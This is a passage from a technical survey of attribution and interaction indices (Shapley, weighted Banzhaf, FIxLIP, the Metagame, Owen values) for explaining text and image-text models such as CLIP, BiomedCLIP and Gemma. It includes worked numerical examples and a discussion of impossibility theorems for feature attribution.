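Pair scores can show that a model gave a sensible rating for a strange reason. In one example, the caption mentions a doll hanging between two parking meters. The strongest interaction in the explanation is between the text token "doll" and an image patch showing the word "dollar". Baniecki and colleagues comment that the model could be called right for the wrong reasons. CLIP apparently recognized the letters and matched them to the caption. A heat map might have highlighted both "doll" and the patch, but it would not have shown the interaction between them.

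The explanation averages over many masked inputs, and other patches may also contribute, so the example does not prove that CLIP did not use the doll itself. A simple further test would be to cover the word "dollar" in the image and measure how far the similarity falls.

Another example suggests that pairwise interactions are sometimes not enough. In a picture of a clock and a sign, a patch with a "T" and part of an "O" interacts strongly with another patch of the same written word and with "town" in the caption. Baniecki and colleagues suspect a joint effect of all three tokens, which FIxLIP cannot represent and has to spread over the pairs.

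FIxLIP can also draw a graph in which red and blue boxes show the scores of single tokens and lines show the pairs. In a picture of an elephant with a small white bird, the box for "elephant" is red and the box for "bird" is blue. According to the published guide, a blue box marks a token whose removal might raise the similarity, depending on its interactions. The score eᵢ in the box is the token's predicted effect when everything else is masked. Predicting the effect of removing it from the full input requires adding all its pair scores. In the three-word example at p = 0.7, "never" would have a dark blue box, with a score of −2.96. But adding its pair scores of 6.8 and 0.8 gives 4.64, so the fit correctly predicts that removing "never" makes the review much less positive.

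In the published version, Baniecki and colleagues name three limitations. The regression and the search for the best selections could be more efficient, and the current search, which adds tokens one at a time, can miss the best group. No one has yet studied whether people understand these graphs and find them useful. The method also measures interactions only between pairs of tokens.

### Smaller budgets and medical captions

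Two studies from 2026 address the computation FIxLIP requires and its choice of players. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* kept FIxLIP's game but replaced its regression with decision trees, using p = 1/2. On 200 captioned images from MS COCO, with 1,000 to 100,000 model calls, the trees gave higher AID scores than the regression in about the same time. Correcting the trees' remaining errors took about ten times as long and did not improve the result.

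Trees have an advantage at the low end of this range because a tree can include just the few pairs that matter. With 72 players, a pairwise formula has 2,629 coefficients, too many to determine from 1,000 model calls. An analyst with access to the two separate networks can often compute far more values by using the grid, but a model that processes image and text together requires a full run for every value.

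Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, applied FIxLIP to a version of CLIP for medical images. The model's tokenizer splits "saddle embolus", a blood clot lodged where an artery divides, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us", so the explanation spreads the importance of the diagnosis over four fragments. They instead used a grammar program to find phrases and masked each phrase as a whole. This also avoids the problem that the scores of a word's pieces may not add up to the score of the whole word.

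On captions of fewer than ten words, grouping raised the average AID from 0.73 to 0.79, a small gain given standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.41. On captions of more than 30 words, the original tokens did slightly better. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the original tokens capture the model's scattered attention to unimportant words, which grouping them into phrases hides. A faithful explanation should show that attention if the model does respond to such words.

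They put more weight on adjusted R², which subtracts a penalty for every coefficient in the formula. Phrases did far better by this measure on long captions, although ordinary R² values were comparable. However, each grouping defines a different game with different masked inputs, so a higher value may mean only that the new game is easier to predict.

The sampling method, as Rymarski and colleagues describe it, may also have put long captions at a disadvantage. FIxLIP draws masks with probability p and weights them equally. Rymarski and colleagues draw all masks with probability 1/2 and then multiply each squared error by p^|S| · (1−p)^(n−|S|). Both methods aim at the same explanation, but with many tokens, this multiplication gives nearly all the weight to a few masks. For 70 tokens and p = 0.7, a sample of 50,000 masks would be worth fewer than two equally weighted ones. The problem does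 not arise at p = 1/2 and is mild with fewer than 15 players. Unless p was close to 1/2, some of the benefit they attribute to phrases may therefore come from their estimator working better with fewer players.

Their examples still show that such explanations can reveal problems in a medical model. In one scan, the word "arrow" in the caption interacted strongly with a red arrow drawn next to a spinal abnormality. When Rymarski and colleagues turned another scan upside down, its similarity to the caption fell from 0.46 to 0.31, and the explanation shifted from the anatomy to the numbers printed on the image. They conclude that the model often relies on such annotations instead of the disease, and advise extreme caution in interpreting its output.

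## Splitting a token's score by its sources, and choosing among indices, 2026

A pairwise explanation of 72 tokens contains 2,556 pair scores, more than most people can read. Readers often need to know only where one token's score comes from, for example how much of the score of "never" is due to "fails". In May 2026, Baniecki and colleagues proposed a method for this, the Metagame, which treats the token's score as a second game with the other tokens as players.

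### The score of one token as a game

In the Metagame for token i, the value of a coalition S is the score that i receives in a shortened input:

ν(S) = score of i when the analyst keeps only i and the tokens in S

The Shapley value of another token j in this game measures how much j influences the score of i. Baniecki and colleagues call it the meta-attribution of j to i. The empty coalition gives the part that belongs to i alone, and the full coalition gives the original score. Shapley values add up to the difference between these two, so

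score of i = part of i alone + Σ (meta-attribution of j to i), summed over all other tokens j

For "never" in the three-word example, the Metagame has two players:

| Other words kept | Shapley value of "never" |
|---|---|
| none | −1 |
| fails | 1 |
| impress | −2 |
| fails, impress | 4/3 |

"Fails" raises the score of "never" by 2 without "impress" and by 10/3 with it, an average of 8/3. "Impress" changes the score by −1 without "fails" and by 1/3 with it, an average of −1/3. The split is therefore −1 + 8/3 − 1/3 = 4/3, which is positive only because of the contribution from "fails".

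Baniecki and colleagues point out that existing Shapley interactions already contain such a split. Adding half of each of a token's pair scores to its own score gives its Shapley value, and each half can count as the other token's contribution. Faith-Shap, for example, splits the 4/3 for "never" into −5/3 from "never" alone, 3 from "fails" and 0 from "impress".

If the original score is a Shapley value, the Metagame gives exactly the Shapley-Taylor split. The first Shapley value gives i an equal share, a(S)/|S|, of every effect that needs the group S. The second divides this share equally among the other |S| − 1 members, so j receives

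a(S) / (|S|·(|S| − 1))

from each effect that needs both i and j. This is half of what the effect adds to the Shapley-Taylor score of the pair. It is also the same in both directions: "fails" contributes 8/3 to the score of "never", and "never" contributes 8/3 to the score of "fails". For Shapley values, then, the Metagame is a new interpretation of a known index. It produces new numbers only for other kinds of scores.

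### Why the split needs an efficient rule

The parts add up to the original score only because the Shapley value is efficient. If the analyst instead divides the Shapley value of "never" using weighted Banzhaf values with p = 0.7, "fails" receives 0.3·2 + 0.7·10/3 = 2.93 and "impress" receives −0.07. With the −1 for "never" alone, the parts add up to 1.87 instead of 1.33.

At p = 1/2 the total happens to be right, because Shapley and Banzhaf values agree in a game with two players, but with four tokens it is wrong. If a four-token name raises the output by 12 only when it is complete, each token has a Shapley value of 3, which depends entirely on the other three tokens. Splitting that score with Banzhaf values would assign 0.75 to each of those three, leaving a quarter of it unexplained.

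Weighted Banzhaf values can still be the score that is divided, although this rules them out as the rule for dividing it. The Metagame works with any score computable on masked inputs. A weighted Banzhaf value is already a sum of group effects, each multiplied by p^(|S|−1). For "never" at p = 0.7, these are −1 for the word alone, 2.8 for its pair with "fails", −1.4 for its pair with "impress", and 1.96 for the triple, which add up to 2.36. Only the triple's 1.96 needs an efficient rule to divide it between "fails" and "impress", and the Shapley value gives each of them half.

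The pairwise fit offers another split, since a weighted Banzhaf value equals the token's fitted score plus p times its pair scores.

| Score of "never" | Method of splitting | "Never" alone | From "fails" | From "impress" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | Metagame | −1 | 2.67 | −0.33 | 1.33 |
| Shapley | Faith-Shap | −1.67 | 3 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.7 | Metagame | −1 | 3.78 | −0.42 | 2.36 |
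| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.7 | Pairwise fit | −2.96 | 4.76 | 0.56 | 2.36 |

The last two rows differ even in the sign of the contribution from "impress". The fit assigns the triple's full 1.96 to each of the other words, which counts it twice, and subtracts the excess from the part for "never" alone, whereas the Metagame counts it once. The Metagame's −1 is the correct value for what "never" does by itself. The fit's numbers are better for predicting outputs, which the regression optimizes.

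### Scores that use slopes instead of masks

Many attribution methods for neural networks use the slope of the output with respect to each input. Baniecki and colleagues illustrate the Metagame for such methods with the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁·x₂²

and a baseline of zero for both inputs. The first term belongs to x₁ alone. The second is a joint effect, because it vanishes if either input is zero. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the terms are 2 and 18, and the output is 20.

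| Method | x₁ alone | x₁, due to x₂ | x₂ alone | x₂, due to x₁ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial Shapley | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Integrated Hessians | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Metagame on Shapley values | 2 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 20 |
| Metagame on integrated gradients | 2 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Metagame on gradient × input | 2 | 18 | 0 | 36 | 56 |

Serial Shapley and integrated Hessians apply an attribution method to its own results. They also vary the input whose score they are splitting, so part of the joint effect ends up in the columns for single inputs. The Metagame avoids this by keeping that input present throughout. Kjell Hausken and Matthias Mohr had already split the Shapley value in 2001, and Baniecki and colleagues prove that the 2001 construction is the serial Shapley value.

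The last two rows are no longer the same in both directions. Integrated gradients average the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input, and x₂ receives twice the share of x₁ because x₂ is squared. Gradient × input multiplies the slope at the input by the input's value. Its scores add up to 56, although the output is 20, and the Metagame splits those scores without correcting the total.

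Baniecki and colleagues provide a more realistic case by training a 760-parameter transformer to add and subtract whole numbers from −9 to 9, and to give the average answer when symbols are masked. When the problem subtracts −5, the number −5 has little effect alone, because the effects of adding and subtracting it cancel on average. A minus sign with no number after it should have no effect. The Metagame on Shapley values attributes most of the score of −5 to its combination with the minus sign, whereas integrated Hessians give the minus sign an effect of its own.

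### Tests on Gemma, CLIP and an image generator

For language models, Baniecki and colleagues applied the Metagame to AttnLRP, a method that passes relevance back through the network from the output to the input tokens. They averaged the scores over up to 100 tokens of the answer. They used the resulting method, Meta-AttnLRP, to explain Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on 21 prompts. Each prompt had two to four pairs of tokens that people had marked as belonging together.

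It recovered pairs such as "honey" and "butter" in a question about a vegan recipe, "market" and "crash" in a financial text, and "not" and "bad" in a travel review. In a radiology report, the presence of "embolism" raised the importance of "pulmonary", but masking "pulmonary" would also raise the importance of "embolism". A symmetric pair score could not show this difference. Model size did not significantly affect the results.

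The test measured the share of marked pairs that ranked among the top 15 percent or less of all pairs. For comparison, ordinary AttnLRP scores were used to rank each pair by the absolute value of the sum of its two tokens' scores. This rule ranks a pair with scores of 3 and −3 last, although both tokens matter, so such pairs favor Meta-AttnLRP. Baniecki and colleagues describe the analysis as "a systematic qualitative showcase of a few prompts" and say that a rigorous comparison would also require inserting and deleting pairs of tokens.

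The results for image-text models are more extensive. The players are the caption's words, and a coalition's value is the score of one image patch when only those words remain. This splits one heat map into a separate map for each word. The table shows results from the pointing game, which tests whether scores link each word to the right photograph. The first two columns are for CLIP with 196 patches.

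| Method | CLIP, one object | CLIP, four objects | MetaCLIP-2, four objects | SigLIP-2 with large patches, four objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Meta-Attention | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Meta-Grad-ECLIP | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| FIxLIP | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| exCLIP | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.46 |

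The rise from 0.25 to 0.90 for attention on CLIP mostly confirms that one map cannot point to four objects at once. Meta-Attention's lead over FIxLIP, 0.90 to 0.79, is more informative because both methods score pairs of a word and a patch. On SigLIP-2, however, FIxLIP beats Meta-Attention. When a caption has few words, the Metagame can be computed exactly and quickly, while FIxLIP and exCLIP take much longer. Changing how words are removed altered the results by at most 0.05.

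However, the pointing game measures only whether the scores pick out the right location. Meta-Attention's scores describe changes in an attention map, so if that map misrepresents what the model relies on, the split will misrepresent it too.

Baniecki and colleagues also improved ConceptAttention, which locates words such as "cat" in the pictures that an image generator produces. Each word's map depends on which other words are listed with it, so they averaged the map over different lists with Shapley weights. On Pascal VOC images with several objects, this raised the share of correctly labeled pixels from 61 to 80 percent. The generator runs only once for all the lists, because they affect only the last step of the calculation. Since the method averages maps rather than dividing a total, it doesn't require efficiency, and weighted Banzhaf weights would be equally legitimate.

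### Which principles favor which index

An analyst who wants only one score per token still has to choose an index. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, compared several by seven principles. Four are standard: efficiency, symmetry, weak anonymity (renaming the tokens only renames the scores) and the null player principle (a token that never changes the output scores 0). The other three come from research on explanations:

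- success: unless the output is always 0, at least one token has a nonzero score
- counterfactuality: each score has the same sign as the leave-one-out score, or is zero when that score is zero
- quantitative counterfactuality: each score equals the leave-one-out score

The table adds weighted Banzhaf values. The results for these values follow from their formula and match those that Naudot and colleagues give for p = 1/2. "Monotone" means that the principle holds if adding a token never lowers the output, and "strictly monotone" means that it holds if adding a token always raises the output.

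| Principle | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Weighted Banzhaf, 0 < p < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | no | yes | no |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes |
| Null player | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak anonymity | yes | yes | yes |
| Success | strictly monotone | monotone | monotone |
| Counterfactuality | yes | strictly monotone | strictly monotone |
| Quantitative counterfactuality | yes | no | no |

Efficiency is the only listed principle that separates Shapley from Banzhaf, and Shapley satisfies it. The list omits 2-efficiency, the property that distinguishes Banzhaf, as well as resistance to noise and accuracy on masked inputs, which were the main reasons for using weighted Banzhaf values. The comparison is therefore useful for ruling out an index that lacks a property the analyst needs, but not for ranking indices by how many principles they satisfy.

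The success principle is too strict to help with the choice. A linear index reduces the 2ⁿ − 1 outputs for nonempty sets of n tokens to n scores. For two or more tokens, some game with nonzero outputs must therefore give every token a score of 0. Naudot and colleagues show this for the Shapley value with a three-player game that is worth 1 for the first player alone or for the other two together, and 0 otherwise. The Banzhaf values in this game are also 0. The weighted Banzhaf value at p = 0.7 gives the first player −0.4, but there are other games where it gives every player 0.

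Counterfactuality matters more in practice, because people may act on a score by deleting a token. In the three-word example, "fails" has a Banzhaf value of 0, although deleting it lowers the output by 4. All three weighted Banzhaf values have the correct sign for any p above 0.5. More generally, if deleting each token on its own changes the output, all signs are correct once p is close enough to 1. Naudot and colleagues recommend the leave-one-out score for decisions about individual features, and averages such as Shapley and Banzhaf values for a broader picture.

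The results for monotone games are of little help with text, because a word such as "fails" can lower the output in one context and raise it in another. In a strictly monotone game, every score is positive anyway.

Zheng and colleagues provide another basis for choosing p. They consider OR effects, which any one word in a group can trigger, as well as effects that need all the words. In "This movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective may be enough to make the review negative. They prove that the Shapley and Banzhaf values each give a word the same share of an OR effect as of an effect that needs the whole group.

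Other weighted Banzhaf values treat the two kinds differently. A word contributes to an OR effect only if all the other words in the group are absent, so its share is (1−p)^(|S|−1) instead of p^(|S|−1). For three words at p = 0.7, the share is 0.09 for an OR effect and 0.49 for an effect that needs all three. A high p therefore gives more weight to phrases that must be complete and less to repeated evidence, and a low p does the reverse.

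### Scores for whole words and for input length

Naudot and colleagues also include the Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977 for players that belong to known groups. It applies Shapley weights twice, first between groups and then within each group. Their example is a fraud detector in which a location mismatch, a foreign internet address and VPN use all describe the circumstances of a login.

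In the three-word example with "never" and "fails" as a group, the Owen values are 1 for "never", 0 for "fails" and 2 for "impress". They add up to 3, the score of the full text, and the first two add up to 1, the score of "never fails" as a single token. The Owen values in a group of any size add up to the group's score as a single token, because the Shapley weights inside the group divide exactly what the whole group contributes. Shapley and Banzhaf values do not guarantee this. However, the Owen value does not satisfy symmetry, because two tokens with identical effects can score differently if they belong to different groups.

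The same construction works with weighted Banzhaf weights between words and Shapley weights within them. The scores of a word's pieces then add up to the word's weighted Banzhaf value for any p. As in the Metagame, an efficient rule is necessary only where the analyst divides a score, which here means dividing a word's score among its pieces.

Another group of indices depends only on how many tokens are present, not which ones. The cardinality-based Shapley value is the change in the average output when the number of tokens rises by one. In the three-word example, the average outputs are 0, −1/3, −2/3 and 3, so the changes are −1/3, −1/3 and 11/3. Almost all of the praise appears only with the third word. If the three changes were equal, the weighted Banzhaf values would have the same total at every p. Changes this uneven suggest that the choice of p will matter.

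A model can also learn the balance between two indices. *NeuroGame Transformer* (Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model in which each token's importance in the attention mechanism is a learned mixture of its normalized Shapley and Banzhaf values. The model reached 86.4 percent accuracy on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but this result does not show which index explains an existing model better.

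### When scores fail to predict behavior

A more basic objection applies to most of these indices. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that attributions that are both linear and complete (their term for efficient) can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model behaves. The theorem covers Shapley values and integrated gradients. It requires a moderately rich class of models, which neural networks easily satisfy.

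For example, suppose two loan models each take income as their only input, the applicant's income is 5, and masking replaces it with 0. Model A's output equals the income. Model B's output rises from 0 to 9 as income goes from 0 to 1, then falls by 1 for each further unit. Both models output 0 for the masked input and 5 for the applicant, so income scores 5 in both. But a small raise would increase A's output and reduce B's, so a prediction of its effect based on the score alone would be wrong for at least one model.

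Weighted Banzhaf values are linear but not complete in general, so the theorem as stated does not cover them, but the example still applies. Income is the only player, so the only coalition of other players is the empty one, and income's weighted Banzhaf value is 5 at every p. The values are also independent of p for any model that adds up separate functions of its inputs, because each input contributes the same amount to every coalition. On such models, weighted Banzhaf values are complete and equal the Shapley values. The objection therefore applies to weighted Banzhaf values even though they are not complete on every model.

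Although a token cannot increase slightly, as an income can, an analyst may want to know what would happen if another word replaced it. The score of "never" only compares the word with a mask. Two models can give the same output as each other for "never" and for the mask but different outputs for "rarely", and no average over masked inputs will distinguish them.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. This is good advice when the question is as specific as the effect of "rarely", which takes only one additional run to measure. Attribution scores are more useful for deciding which of several hundred words to investigate.

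A second reply is that the theorem shows only that counterexamples exist, not that trained models usually resemble them. In the removal tests of SPEX and FIxLIP, scores predicted the behavior of actual models well. But those tests only masked tokens, so they provide no evidence about replacing words.

Naudot and colleagues defend the indices by attributing their failures to the choice of game. They discuss a related dispute in which João Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang showed that Shapley values can conflict with a formal definition of which features are relevant. In later work with Olivier Létoffé, the same two researchers attributed such failures to the choice of v rather than to the Shapley value. In the loan example, changing the baseline from 0 to 4.9 gives income a score of 0.1 in model A and −0.1 in model B, which correctly predicts the direction of a small change. This defense works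 here only because the analyst designed the game around the specific question, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives another impossibility result, about retraining. When two features are strongly correlated, such as an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio, two equally good models can rely on different ones, depending on the random seed. A ranking that is faithful to each model then changes with the seed, so it is not stable. Only reporting a tie avoids this conflict, so no ranking can be faithful and stable and also order every pair of features. The argument does not assume efficiency, so it also applies to weighted Banzhaf values whenever they rank the two features differently in the two models.

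Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models, which reduced reversals to below 1 percent. This is feasible for small models of tabular data, but hardly for a large language model. If "never" outranks "impress" in one sentiment model, an equally accurate model trained with another seed may reverse their order, but this does not make the explanation of either model wrong.
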